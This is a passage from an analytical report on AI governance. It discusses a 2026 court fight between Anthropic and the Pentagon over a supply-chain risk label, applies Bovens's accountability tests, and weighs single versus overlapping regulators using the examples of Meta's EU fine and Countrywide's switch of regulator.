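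The judges in Washington also disagreed about what the law means. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and its members have an interest in how the law is read.

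On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. There was no news of a decision by early December.

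### Was this accountability?

On the surface, the dispute has every element of Bovens's definition. Anthropic explained its position over months of emails, the Pentagon questioned it and passed judgment, and severe consequences followed.

But the Pentagon was a customer that wanted better terms, so it was judging its own dispute. It had accepted the same two limits for more than a year, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, before it changed its demands. Anthropic also had no chance to answer the formal accusation before the penalty took effect, and it saw the documents behind the decision only after it sued. A forum has to hear the actor on the charge it is deciding, and the earlier emails were about contract wording, not the accusation.

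The Pentagon was mostly a very powerful buyer bargaining hard. The real accountability relationship was in the courts, where the Pentagon was the party held to account. It had to hand over its records and defend its reasons to judges it had not chosen, and it lost in San Francisco.

A government could still legitimately hold Anthropic to account for how it treats military customers. If the company had secretly weakened Claude for the Pentagon, officials would have been right to investigate and punish it. But they would have needed evidence of the sabotage, and Michael's memo was mainly about what Anthropic might do.

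### Three tests, and too much accountability

Bovens and colleagues propose three tests for whether an accountability arrangement works. They designed the tests for public authorities, so the tests fit the Pentagon better than they fit Anthropic.

| Test | What it asks | In the Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic control | Can elected representatives find out what officials did, and change it? | The president backed the decision. Congress received letters that did not say which milder measures the Pentagon had considered |
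| Prevention of abuse | Can an outside body investigate officials and punish them for misusing power? | One court examined the Pentagon's reasons closely, while another deferred to it on national security |
| Learning | Do officials get honest feedback and improve? | Suppliers learned that it can be expensive to tell the Pentagon what a model can't do safely |

An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on another. A judge who overrules a minister may prevent an abuse but also block what voters wanted. Severe penalties deter misconduct, but people who fear them become defensive and stop admitting mistakes. Bovens and colleagues recommend using all three tests together and don't rank them.

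For AI developers, the conflict between deterrence and learning matters most, because much of what outsiders know comes from companies' own disclosures. Aviation regulators have dealt with this for decades by treating honestly reported mistakes more leniently than concealed ones. An AI regulator could do the same and keep its heaviest fines for companies that hide incidents.

Bovens and colleagues also warn that there can be too much accountability. They give four signs of overload: the demands take up an extraordinary amount of time, many of the standards contradict one another, the standards go far beyond good practice elsewhere, or they encourage people to work around them. Overloaded people may get better at satisfying their inspectors without getting better at their jobs.

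The largest AI developers can hire as many lawyers as they need, so time is not a serious problem for them, but it could be for a company of 20 people. Contradictory standards affect developers of any size. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep users' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence. OpenAI had promised to erase deleted conversations within 30 days, and European law gives people a right to have their data erased. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Anthropic has also faced conflicting pressure. The Pentagon punished it for keeping limits on its models, and the MisAnthropic Statement attacked it for dropping a commitment to pause.

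### Several judges at once

Several forums can make up for each other's failures, especially when each gathers its own evidence. Suppose each of three regulators would miss a particular violation 40 percent of the time. If they investigate separately, all three will miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same report from the developer, the chance that all three miss it could stay at 40 percent. Still, the risk of contradictory orders is a good argument for having a single regulator, which companies often ask for.

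European privacy law shows how overlapping regulators can correct one another. By putting its European headquarters in Dublin, Meta in effect chose the Irish data protection authority as its lead regulator. In a case about sending Europeans' data to the United States, the Irish authority proposed to stop the transfers but not to fine the company. Regulators in other countries objected, and in 2023 a joint European board made the Irish authority impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

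American banking shows what can happen when a company has the final say over who regulates it. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, by changing the type of licence it held. The Office relied on fees from the companies it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Countrywide was close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the Office.

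Forums can check one another only if one forum's approval doesn't stop the others from acting. A developer gains little from finding a friendly regulator if a less friendly one can still investigate it. This is a reason to be cautious about a federal law that would override the American states' AI laws. A strong federal regulator would give developers one clear set of rules, but if it lost interest, no state could step in.

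A government agency can benefit from having several judges too. Because the Pentagon invoked two laws, it could keep Claude out of its systems by winning in only one court, while Anthropic had to win in both. Overlapping forums also need a higher court to settle their disagreements. Two federal courts have now given opposite accounts of why the Pentagon acted, and if the full Washington court doesn't resolve the conflict, only the Supreme Court can settle it for the whole country.
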